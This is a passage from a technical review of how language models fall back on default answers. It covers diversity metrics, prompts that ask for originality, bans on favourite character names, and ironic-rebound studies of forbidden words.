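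$$A = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{i\in K} c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{i\notin K} c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}}_{\text{emergent}}$$

In the example, A and B are known. All of the 0.396 is known before the request and emergent afterwards, which indicates displacement. The table also shows two other possible outcomes.

| Answers | Modal share | Agreement rate | Known part | Emergent part | Effective number |
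|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request: 60 A, 20 B, 20 different | 60% | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0 | 4.7 |
| After: 60 C, 20 D, 20 different | 60% | 0.396 | 0 | 0.396 | 4.7 |
| After: 40 A, 60 different | 40% | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0 | 23 |
| After: 10 A, 90 different | 10% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 | 79 |

When 10 of 100 answers are A and the other 90 are all different, the model has mostly left its default without a new one replacing it. When 40 are A, the agreement rate has fallen by more than half and the effective number has risen almost fivefold, but the model still gives its old default two times in five. No single column is enough to describe these outcomes.

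The 2% limit is a convention, and the number of appearances it requires depends on the sample size. An idea must appear twice in 100 answers to count as known, but only once in 50. An emergent answer needn't be new to the model. C could have been among the 20 answers that appeared once before the request, and it would still count as emergent if it rose to 60 afterward. This is reasonable because the aim is to detect new repetition. A neutral prompt can also produce some emergent repetition, so the relevant figure is the difference between the amount under the request and the amount under the neutral prompt.

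Experimenters should calculate these figures for each model separately. If 15 models all compare time to a river and, after the request, each switches to a different image and uses it every time, the pooled answers will contain 15 equally common images instead of one, but every model will still be completely repetitive. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues report variety within models, between models and in the pooled answers.

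### Measuring distance with embeddings

Counting treats all differences as equal. If the grouping separates streams from rivers, a move from river to stream counts as much as a move from river to sandwich. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three components of diversity: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how much the categories differ). The three counting measures capture variety, balance or both, but not disparity.

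Embeddings can capture disparity, and they don't require anyone to group the answers first. The most common measure is the mean pairwise similarity, where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Some researchers report one minus the mean pairwise similarity, which is the mean pairwise distance. The weakness of both measures is that the embedding reflects wording and format as well as ideas. Suppose two river metaphors have an average similarity of 0.85, and a river metaphor and a thief metaphor have 0.70. A set with 80% river metaphors and 20% thief metaphors then averages about 0.80. A set with only river metaphors could also average 0.80 if its wording varied more. Rewording the second set further would lower its average similarity without adding an idea.

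In real answers, similarity is only loosely related to whether two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers with the same idea to pairs with different ideas. For the typical prompt, the same-idea pair had the higher similarity about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing one component of diversity at a time. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three components. Graph Entropy, which links the items into a network and summarizes its structure, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest component to detect. The ranking may not carry over to answers to one prompt, because their real texts came from different Wikipedia topics, which differ much more than two metaphors about time do.

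Another common measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions the answers vary in. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the embeddings along the $i$-th of a set of independent directions. The effective rank applies the entropy formula to each direction's share of the total variance:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Dividing by the total makes the effective rank independent of how far apart the answers are. If a model alternates between one river sentence and one thief sentence, the effective rank is 1 even though the answers contain two ideas, because all the variance lies along the line between them. A model that always uses a river but varies its vocabulary and sentence structure equally in ten independent directions gets an effective rank of 10 for a single idea.

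Among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, metaphors about time had the highest mean similarity within models (0.85), so they were the least varied by that measure. They were the second most varied by effective rank, because the small differences between river metaphors pointed in many directions. The Vendi Score, one of the measures that Su and colleagues tested, is less prone to treating such small differences as variety. It applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, and stays close to 1 when all the answers are close together.

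The choice of measure affects whether a request to be different appears to work. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled answers rose from 44 to 120, and the average within a model rose from 17 to 29. The effective number of ideas, based on Claude Fable 5's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. But there are also signs that the ideas changed. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to 34%, and the proportion of answers that fitted no common idea roughly doubled from 20%. The labelling kept only ideas that appeared at least ten times in 100 answers, so it would have missed a successful departure, in which the answers spread over many rare ideas. Counting every idea, however rare, would be a better test than either measure.

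### Unusual answers that are bad

A model can easily depart from its defaults by making mistakes. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined why departures and mistakes often occur together. They took the possible next tokens at points in a text, let the model finish the text after each one, and had another model judge the results. In a story by Qwen3.5-35B, tokens that led to acceptable continuations were scattered among unacceptable ones far down the probability ranking. An unlikely continuation may be fresh or may make no sense, so a model that simply moves towards less likely text will produce some of both.

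Their solution is to measure validity and diversity separately. Validity is the probability that an answer is acceptable. Diversity is the effective number of answers among the acceptable ones only, divided by how many acceptable answers exist:

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

Here $V$ is the set of acceptable answers, $\tilde p$ is the model's distribution over them, and $H$ is the entropy of that distribution. For example, there are ten prime numbers below 30. If a model is asked for one and answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its validity is 1 and its diversity is 2/10. If it also starts to answer 21, which isn't prime, its validity falls but its diversity doesn't rise.

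Nobody can list all acceptable metaphors, so open-ended tasks need an approximate check. Mozo Quesada and colleagues looked up the characters' names in official registers of real names, and found that forbidding a model's favourite names cut the proportion of registered English names from 52% to 20%. An invented name can suit a fantasy story, so the drop is only a rough sign of lower quality. Automatic scores also have biases. Haase and colleagues found that longer ideas tended to get higher originality scores, with a correlation of 0.35, so a request that makes answers longer could raise the score without making the ideas more original.

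Another approach is to combine originality and quality in one number. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, an earlier version of *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, define the novelty of a text as the harmonic mean of its originality $o$ and its quality $q$:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

Originality is the fraction of short word sequences in the text that don't occur in the model's training data. Quality is a score from GPT-4o, rescaled from 0 to 1. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. A text with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.55.

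One study tested five models from the OLMo and Pythia families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on story endings, lines of poetry and practical problems that require an unusual use of everyday objects. GPT-4o's quality scores correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62. The base models' answers were less novel on average than the tasks' reference answers. For OLMo-7B, the gap was 8% for stories, 30% for poetry and 39% for the practical problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so the 8% gap isn't a comparison with people.

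Padmakumar and colleagues tried to get more novelty out of OLMo-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version, by prompting. When a prompt explained their definition of novelty and asked for it, quality fell on all three tasks. Novelty, measured with five-word sequences, rose by only 0.003 for stories and 0.008 for poetry, and fell by 0.074 for the practical problems. They also tried denial prompting, in which GPT-4o lists the main concepts in an answer and the next prompt forbids them. After three rounds, quality was again lower on every task, and novelty improved slightly for stories and poetry but not for the practical problems. Post-training had raised novelty over the base model by much more, 0.070 for stories, 0.336 for poetry and 0.126 for the practical problems. In these experiments, asking for novelty mostly increased originality while lowering quality, whereas post-training improved the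 combination of the two. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and only one pair shows the effect of post-training.

The novelty score helps catch originality that comes at the expense of quality, but it can't detect a departure by itself, because any wording absent from the training data counts as original. That includes a river metaphor in new words, or a startling image that the model repeats in each of its next hundred answers.

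## Asking for an unusual answer

People who want a less predictable answer usually ask for one with a word such as "creative" or "original". One large test of such requests came out of the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind. Jiang and colleagues had tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one, and found that the answers were still similar. They concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, particularly since the human ratings that min-p's own developers collected show no clear gain in variety. Their own test changed the prompt instead of the sampling method.

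### Six prompts for a metaphor

The experiment used 15 models: six from Anthropic (up to Claude Opus 4.6), five from OpenAI (versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and four from Google (up to Gemini 3.1 Pro). The 12 topics were time, love, hope, change, silence, the Internet, ambition, friendship, nature, travel, food and beauty. Each model wrote 50 metaphors per topic for each of six prompts, which makes 54,000 answers. One prompt was the plain "Write a metaphor about time", with the topic filled in. The researchers wrote the other five before they saw any results:

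- The first adds the word "creative" to the plain prompt.
- The second asks for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés.
- The third asks for inspiration from an unexpected domain and offers "bonus points" for creativity and originality.
- The fourth casts the model as a poet known for startling imagery.
- The fifth, the "choose otherwise" prompt, tells the model to consider what most language models would produce and then deliberately choose a different approach.

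With the plain prompt, 604 of the 750 answers (80.5%) compared time to a river. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a thief in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some answers listed several metaphors. Only five models gave such lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 86% of its answers, and OpenAI's models never did. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and no other image exceeded 5.2%.

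Most of the other topics had weaker defaults. In labelled samples of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea made up 72% of the answers about change and 68% of those about time, but only 23% of those about nature.

All five rewordings increased the variety of the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety in three ways, both within single models and in the pooled answers, which gives 30 comparisons with the plain prompt. In 25 of them, the rewording increased variety on all 12 topics. Length doesn't explain the gains, since the poet prompt had the largest effect and its answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain prompt's.

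The "choose otherwise" prompt, which told the models to avoid what most models would say, had the smallest effect on the mean distance between pooled answers. It raised this distance by about 10%, compared with 30% for the poet prompt. Adding the single word "creative" also had a larger effect.

Claude Fable 5 also labelled the ideas for two of the rewordings, and here the two look almost the same:

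| Measure, averaged over 12 topics | Plain prompt | Poet prompt | "Choose otherwise" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between pooled answers | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Most common idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Answers that fit no common idea | 20% | 39–45% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

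The poet prompt increased the distance three times as much as the "choose otherwise" prompt, but the labels show hardly any difference in ideas. Much of the extra distance probably comes from more colourful wording.

Both prompts moved the models away from their defaults. With the "choose otherwise" prompt, the most common idea made up 20% of all answers, down from 39%. The old default can't be more common than the most common idea, so its average share fell to 20% or less, provided the labeller divided the ideas the same way each time. The requests therefore cut the old defaults by roughly half or more, although some of this could be due to parts of the wording that don't ask for a different answer.

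It is less clear what replaced them. The small rise in the effective number of ideas could easily be due to chance (the smallest p-value was 0.39). But the labelling left out any idea with fewer than ten answers in a sample of 100, so the unclassifiable answers might contain many new ideas or just odd variants of old ones. Schaeffer and colleagues list the images only for the plain prompt, so their results don't show what replaced the river.

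The cut-off of ten also hides one kind of displacement. Each sample drew evenly on the 15 models, so each model supplied only six or seven answers. If every model responded to "choose otherwise" by switching to its own new metaphor and repeating it, no metaphor would reach ten, and all of these answers would count as unclassifiable.

The embeddings are evidence against the extreme case, in which every model settles on its own new metaphor. That would have made each model's answers more alike and moved different models' answers further apart. Instead, each model's answers became more varied, and with the "choose otherwise" prompt the models' average answers were slightly closer together than before. The results still allow for a milder version, in which each model often uses a few new metaphors.

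### Requests for novelty in other tasks

A general instruction to be novel did little in an earlier experiment. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted two answers as distinct if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The classifier they trained to make that judgment agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. They collected ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from 20 models. The average number of distinct answers ranged from 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.7 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers shown in the paper, while eight people named eight different cars.

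On 100 of the prompts, the researchers tried to get more varied answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, to tell the model that it was "a producer of unique answers" and that it tried to give each user a novel one. This increased variety only slightly, as did paraphrasing the question. When the researchers kept all the answers in one conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight people.

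These models could therefore produce the alternatives. With the system prompt, the model has to differ from answers that it gave to other users and can't see. In a single conversation, the earlier answers are part of the text, so the model doesn't have to work out its usual answer. The comparison suggests that recognizing the default is harder than finding an alternative, at least for these models from 2024 and early 2025.

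Haase and colleagues found a clearer effect when they asked models for uses for a plastic bottle. One of their ten prompts told the models to avoid generic ideas, such as holding water or storing things, and to aim for unusual, clever or surprising uses. This prompt produced an average originality score of 3.81 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for the basic prompt. Scores rose for all 12 models, with gains ranging from 0.06 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which already had the highest score, to 0.55 for GPT OSS 120B. The basic prompt also asked for "original and creative ideas", so the gain comes from making the request stronger and more specific.

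However, the average list also shrank from 58 ideas to 24, and GPT-5.1's fell from 216 to 61. A model can raise its average originality without any new ideas by leaving out its most ordinary ones. But scores can also rise without much shorter lists. A prompt asking the models to think across domains such as art, survival and science fiction raised average originality to 3.88, with lists almost as long as before (55 ideas).

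Thinking before answering did not help by itself. A prompt that asked the models to consider the bottle's physical features and possible modifications before listing ideas scored 3.46, about the same as the basic prompt. This is some evidence that the "choose otherwise" prompt works because it asks for a different approach, and not just because it asks the model to think first, although the tasks are quite different.

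Another limitation of the originality score is that it rates each idea separately, so a model that suggests the same unusual uses in every list would still score well.

Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, tested single words instead of whole instructions. They asked eight open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-30B, for versions of 500 dishes from various countries, using keywords such as "novel", "surprising", "authentic" and "traditional". They then measured how far the words in each recipe diverged from those in human recipes for the dish. Requests for novelty did not systematically produce more divergence than requests for tradition. Divergence depended much more on the model than on the keyword.

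One reason may be that the "traditional" recipes were already unusual by human standards. Nearly all the models' recipes diverged more from the human reference recipes than other people's recipes did, with or without a change of country. The models also relied heavily on the same common ingredients, such as onion, garlic, salt and oil, whatever the cuisine.

This result is weaker evidence about departures from a model's defaults than it appears, because Carichon and colleagues compared the recipes with human ones rather than with the model's own usual recipe. An "authentic" couscous and a "surprising" one could be equally far from the human version and have little in common with each other. The models also ran at temperature 0, which gives one recipe per prompt, so we can't tell how varied a model's "surprising" recipes would be.

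The most suggestive case of a new stock answer comes from physics. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents that searched simulated particle collisions for traces of an unknown particle. The agents received about 122,000 collisions, of which 772 contained the particle, and a second dataset without it. In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the lead agent to propose at least five approaches and proceed with the "most promising but unique" one. They ran each version 16 times with GPT-4.1.

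In most runs with this instruction, the agent examined the data, saw that the two datasets had very similar summary statistics, and decided to look for outliers without using the second dataset as a contrast. It usually used an algorithm called Isolation Forest. Listing five ideas first didn't prevent the runs from converging. When the prompt also said that machine learning seemed to be necessary, the agent chose from a much wider range of methods, though this hint didn't rule out Isolation Forest, which is itself a machine-learning method. The remark about the subject matter widened the choice more than the request for something unique did.

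The repetition may have other explanations. The agent was told to find a method that was promising as well as unique, and every run started from the same data, so a careful human analyst might also make the same choice each time. Diefenbacher and colleagues focus on performance rather than choice of method when they compare these runs with the default prompt. This leaves it unclear whether Isolation Forest was already the agent's usual choice or the request replaced a different default with it.

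### A new subject in the same voice

Models have defaults in style as well as content, and the style can persist when the content changes. The best tests of style ask a model to write like a particular person. This is easier than a request to "be different" in one respect, because the prompt contains examples of the style to adopt.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, to imitate more than 400 ordinary writers of emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts. Each prompt contained five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what the new text should say. The summary kept the content fixed so the researchers could concentrate on style. They collected more than 40,000 texts per model and compared them with the writers' real work.

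The models imitated writers fairly closely in news and email but poorly in blogs and forums, where people write less formally. Their texts often fell back into a generic tone, and adding more samples helped little. GPTZero, an AI detector, still easily recognized the imitations as AI-written, although it had classified 99–100% of the writers' own texts as human.

Newer models have similar difficulties. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with especially consistent styles. They measured the distance between texts with an embedding model that is sensitive to authorship. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. A threshold of 0.26 best separated the two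 groups, so an imitation succeeded if its distance from the reviewer's real text was below 0.26.

Most of the models had trouble meeting this standard, whether the prompt was simple or gave detailed guidance on style. Their texts mostly clustered well away from the reviews they were supposed to imitate. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than people reuse their own.

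An instruction can still move a model's style part of the way toward the one requested. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a study by Mikros in which GPT-4o imitated an author. Statistical measures of style could distinguish the imitations from the author's real texts, but the imitations were closer to those texts than GPT-4o's ordinary writing was. The imitations were also consistent with each other, so GPT-4o had adopted a recognizable style somewhere between its own and the author's.

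Style may be harder to change than content because it depends on many small choices. A model chooses the image for a metaphor once, and a sentence of reasoning beforehand can redirect that choice. But its preferences for certain words, rhythms and sentence lengths affect the whole text, and neither the model nor the user could probably list them all. A user who asks for something different may therefore get a new idea in a familiar style. This counts as a departure by the definition used here, even though a reader might not notice much difference.

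### Rarer answers or a second stock answer

A request for originality could make a model's existing rare answers more likely, or it could trigger a second stock answer that training has associated with words such as "creative" and "unexpected". The second possibility is plausible because a few words of context can change a default completely, as Fortier and colleagues found when they added an assistant's greeting to a base model's prompt.

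The metaphors about time show what the first explanation predicts. Of the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 525 used a river, 32 a thief, 24 a weaver and 22 a sculptor, and 14 used something else. Suppose a request removes the river and leaves the other images in the same proportions. There are 92 answers left, so the new shares are:

$$\text{thief } \tfrac{32}{92} = 35\%, \quad \text{weaver } \tfrac{24}{92} = 26\%, \quad \text{sculptor } \tfrac{22}{92} = 24\%, \quad \text{others } \tfrac{14}{92} = 15\%$$

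The effective number of images, with the rare ones grouped together, roughly doubles from 1.9 to 3.8, but three images still account for 85% of the answers. Asking for an unusual answer can produce a new set of common answers even if the model has no special "creative" response, because its second, third and fourth most common answers are also much more frequent than the rest. If a single model has one strong runner-up, its new default could be almost as dominant as the old one.

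Repetition after a request is not enough to establish the second explanation; the proportions have to change as well. If a thief appears in 5% of the plain answers and about 35% of the answers after the request, the model may just be moving down its existing list. But the request has created a new preference if an image goes from fewer than 1% of the plain answers to 40%.

None of these experiments reports both sets of proportions for individual models, but they do rule out some simple accounts. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the old defaults became less common, which shows that a request can change more than the wording. Answers also became more varied within models, and more of them were unclassifiable, so it is unlikely that each model merely switched to one new metaphor. Zhang and colleagues found that models could supply many more alternatives than they gave in response to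 a general request for novelty. But the physics agents made nearly the same choice every time, even though they were asked for a unique one.

The first explanation fits the metaphors better, but the second remains a serious possibility for tasks where one answer looks like the obvious unconventional choice. The second also fits the stories in which a general instruction to avoid clichéd names left the names as repetitive as before, although the models may have failed to recognize their own clichés.

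Schaeffer and colleagues' data could do much to settle the question for metaphors. They have 50 answers from each model to every prompt and topic, but for the "choose otherwise" prompt they labelled only two samples of six or seven answers per model and topic. Labelling all 50 would show whether Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, replaces its river metaphor with many images or with one, and whether it ever used those images when it wasn't asked for something different.

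## Forbidding the usual answer

A user who already knows a model's default can forbid it, so the model only has to avoid that answer and find another. In the largest experiment on this, Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried eight strategies for getting models to name characters in fiction, most of them meant to stop the same few names from recurring.

### Eight ways to name a character

The researchers tested 20 models, mostly small or cheap ones such as Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3.6 35B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They counted versions that reason before answering, or that accept images, as separate models. Each model wrote about 200 stories per strategy, 40% of them in English and the rest split equally among Spanish, French and German. Every story had to include five given pictograms in order, which kept their structure similar. Including some extra runs, the models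 wrote 44,782 stories.

With the plain prompt, the agreement rate averaged 0.073. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used Elias 75 times, and Qwen 3.6 used Elara 74 times. The names the models use most are not simply the ones parents choose most. In French, Leo made up 16.6% of the characters but only 0.7% of births. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names was among the five most popular in the official register.

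The other seven strategies were:

- **General instruction.** The prompt tells the model to avoid clichéd names.
- **Ban.** The prompt lists the model's own 20 most common names and forbids them.
- **Two passes.** The model writes the story with placeholders and names the characters in a second step.
- **Reviewer.** A second agent looks up the names in a database of earlier stories. It requests a revision if a name has appeared more than three times for that model or in more than 1% of all stories.
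- **Candidate sets (three versions).** The model proposes several sets of names and a program picks one. The versions differ in how strongly the program penalizes names that have been frequent: not at all, moderately or strictly.

| Strategy | Change in agreement rate | Emergent part | Share of most common name | Registered names (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | – | 0.002 | 21% | 52% |
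| General instruction | +0.011 | 0.005 | 23% | 46% |
| Ban | −0.051 | 0.014 | 8% | 20% |
| Two passes | −0.043 | 0.011 | 10% | 39% |
| Reviewer | −0.060 | 0.008 | 5% | 38% |
| Candidate sets, no penalty | −0.062 | – | – | 43% |
| Candidate sets, moderate penalty | −0.065 | 0.004 | 3% | 44% |
| Candidate sets, strict | −0.067 | 0.004 | 3% | 44% |

The two middle columns leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters.

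The general instruction was the only strategy that didn't help. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average increase of 0.011 could be due to chance. The instruction didn't help with the opening words of stories either. In one set, the share of stories with the most common opening rose from 32.5% to 53.8%.

Reasoning did not help by itself. Four models were tested both with and without it, and with the plain prompt the reasoning version always had the higher agreement rate, by 0.001 to 0.026. Under the ban, all four reasoning versions repeated themselves less than the versions without reasoning, but the difference was clear only for Qwen 3.6 (0.016 with reasoning and 0.040 without), and each figure comes from a single run. Still, it is plausible that reasoning helps more when the prompt states what to avoid.

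### Where the repetition went

The ban almost eliminated the names it targeted. The known part of the agreement rate, due to the model's old favourites, fell from 0.0703 to 0.0021. But the emergent part, due to other names, rose from about 0.002 to 0.0142, the highest of any strategy. For example, Gemma 3 27B had used Tiber 68 times, and under the ban it used Hemlock 44 times and Fitzwilliam 36 times. Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog, which it used 30 times. Ministral 3 14B had used Elias 30 times and replaced it with Veyra, which it used 42 times.

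The displacement is only partial. The known part fell by 0.068 and the emergent part rose by 0.012, so new names brought back about 18% of the repetition that the ban removed. For the average model, the most common name's share fell from 21% to 8%, so the new names were less concentrated than the old ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues write that the new names concentrate just as heavily, which is true of Veyra but not of the average model.

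Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that became more repetitive under the ban. With the plain prompt, it used proper names in only 12% of its stories. Under the ban, it named characters far more often, using Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times, and its agreement rate rose from 0.028 to 0.081. The researchers suggest that a list of forbidden names implies that names matter. The 0.028 rate is based on only about 30 characters, so the size of the increase is unreliable, but the heavy repetition of Zorvath and Zephyrine is clear.

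The ban also made the names stranger. The share of registered names fell in every language, not just English. It dropped from 65% to 27% in Spanish, 76% to 41% in French and 43% to 9% in German. The strict candidate method excludes much the same names as the ban, yet 44% of its English names were registered, compared with 20% under the ban. The models therefore still had ordinary names available, and a list of forbidden names probably works partly as a request for exotic ones.

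Under the ban, some models even turned to the same exotic name, Zephyr. It was among the three most common names for six of the 20 models, which came from four developers (Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI). With the plain prompt, it was not in any model's top three. Zephyr looks like the second stock answer that a request for originality might trigger. It could also be a rarer name that these models already shared and that moved up when the usual names were banned. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often each model used Zephyr before the ban.

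### Choosing from candidates, with a memory

The strict candidate method reduced repetition the most. It is a version of what Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming, and it works like this:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. The model proposes five complete sets of names and gives a probability for each set, as in Verbalized Sampling.
3. A program scores every proposed name by how common it has been. The score is the larger of two figures: the name's share of the characters in the model's plain stories, and its share of the characters so far in the current run. The second figure counts only once the run has more than 50 named characters.
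4. The program rejects every set that contains a name with a score of 2% or more. Of the remaining sets, it takes the one to which the model gave the highest probability. If no set remains, it takes the one with the lowest total score.
5. The program puts the names into the story and adds them to the running count.

The moderate version replaces the rejection in step 4 with a weighted random draw. If $\hat p_i$ is the model's stated probability for set $i$ and $s_i$ is the total score of its names, the program picks the set with probability

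$$P(i) = \frac{\hat p_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\, e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

where $\lambda$ is 10. Suppose there are only two sets. One contains Elara, has a total score of 0.2 and a stated probability of 60%. The other contains only new names and has a stated probability of 40%. The first set's weight is $0.6 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.08$ and the second's is 0.4, so the program picks Elara about 17% of the time instead of 60%. With $\lambda$ at 0, past frequency has no effect.

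Most of the improvement comes without the memory. Two passes alone removed about 60% of the repetition. Asking for five sets and drawing one at random by the stated probabilities raised the reduction to 89%, and the strict rule with its running count raised it to 95%. The memory matters more over a long run. Without it, Elara remained Qwen 3.5 9B's most common name through all 209 stories, at 9–12% of the characters. With the moderate or strict penalty, Elara stopped being the most common name during the run.

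This memory is outside the model. The program records the earlier names, compares the candidates with them and rejects the common ones, so the model doesn't need to identify or avoid its own default. The method's success therefore isn't evidence that a model can depart from its default on request. It does show that the models can supply varied and fairly ordinary names when a prompt asks for several sets at once.

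The size of the improvement also needs some care, because a rule that rejects frequent names will lower the agreement rate almost by definition. Three readers, one of them the first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced each one. They preferred the strict method's names to the plain prompt's in six of the eight pairs that weren't tied, which could easily be chance.

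These agreement rates also count full names. Under the strict method, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's top three names were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. If only first names count, the strict method and the reviewer score nearly the same, at 0.0100 and 0.0108. The strict method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as the plain prompt, while the ban uses 1.3 times as many.

### Does naming a word make it likelier?

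A ban has to include the forbidden word in the prompt, and words in the context often become more likely to appear in the answer. This may have happened with the name Barnaby. It was Qwen 3.5 9B's third most common name with the plain prompt, so it was presumably on the forbidden list, but the model used it 10 times before the ban and 25 times under it.

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people since 1987, when Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked volunteers not to think of a white bear. Trying to suppress a thought can make it come to mind more often, which is called ironic rebound. Two groups of researchers have looked for ironic rebound in language models and reached different conclusions.

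Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models prompts with a topic and an instruction not to mention a certain word, such as *sheep* in a text about farm animals. They added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, then measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next. For most models, the word was much more likely soon after the ban than after the longest distracting text. The effect was strongest when the distracting text was about the topic and weakest when it repeated the surrounding context.

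They also switched off Llama 3 8B's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. About 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

Mann and colleagues define rebound as an increase over a baseline, the forbidden word's probability after the longest distractors, when the ban is far back in the text. But a word is often more likely to appear when it was mentioned recently than when it was mentioned a thousand tokens ago, even if it was never forbidden. Their neutral prompts omit both the ban and the word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of mentioning it. That would take a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. Several of the models,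 such as GPT-2 Small, also weren't trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B was, and it showed little rebound or even the reverse.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the missing control. For example, they asked the model to describe an arctic environment and either added nothing, asked it to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a network's internal activations whether a concept is present. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average probe score was 0.26 when they left the concept out of the prompt, 0.83 when they forbade it and 0.90 when they asked for it.

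These scores come from the tokens most closely associated with the concept, so a probe can be expected to detect a word that appears in the prompt. A better test describes the forbidden concept without naming it, for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". In that test, the average scores across layers were 0.14 with no mention, 0.55 with the indirect ban and 0.77 with a direct request. The order was the same for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

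*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.1 and other models. The models were told to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as *aquariums*. The word's internal representation was weaker when they were told not to think about it than when they were told to, but it was still above the baseline.

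Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that this is not a true rebound, which would require a forbidden concept to be more active than a requested one. They did find that pattern in a few places. At an early layer, a probe that read only the last token scored 0.67 for the ban and 0.37 for the request. But "Do not mention white bear." ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description." has three more words after it, so the difference may come from how far the concept is from the last token.

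Their evidence that the concept leaks into the answers is weaker. Texts written under a ban were closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts whose prompts never mentioned it, but only by 0.012 on a similarity scale. A request to include the concept raised similarity by 0.12. The reported rate of forbidden words under the ban was zero, but the researchers had already excluded the answers that broke it, leaving 375 of 408. If all 33 missing answers contained the forbidden word, the actual rate was 8%, not far below the 10% for prompts that never mentioned the concept.

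The two groups disagree partly because they compare the ban with different things. A forbidden concept is more active than one the prompt never mentions, but usually less active than one the prompt asks for. Whether a ban backfires therefore depends on how likely the word was to begin with.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this directly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts called for one particular word, such as *Paris* for the capital of France, and Rana compared the word's probability with and without a ban. The average rate of violations followed the curve

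$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

where $P_0$ is the word's probability without the ban. The curve runs from 5% for a word the model would never have used to 45% for one it was certain to use. Individual prompts varied widely around it.

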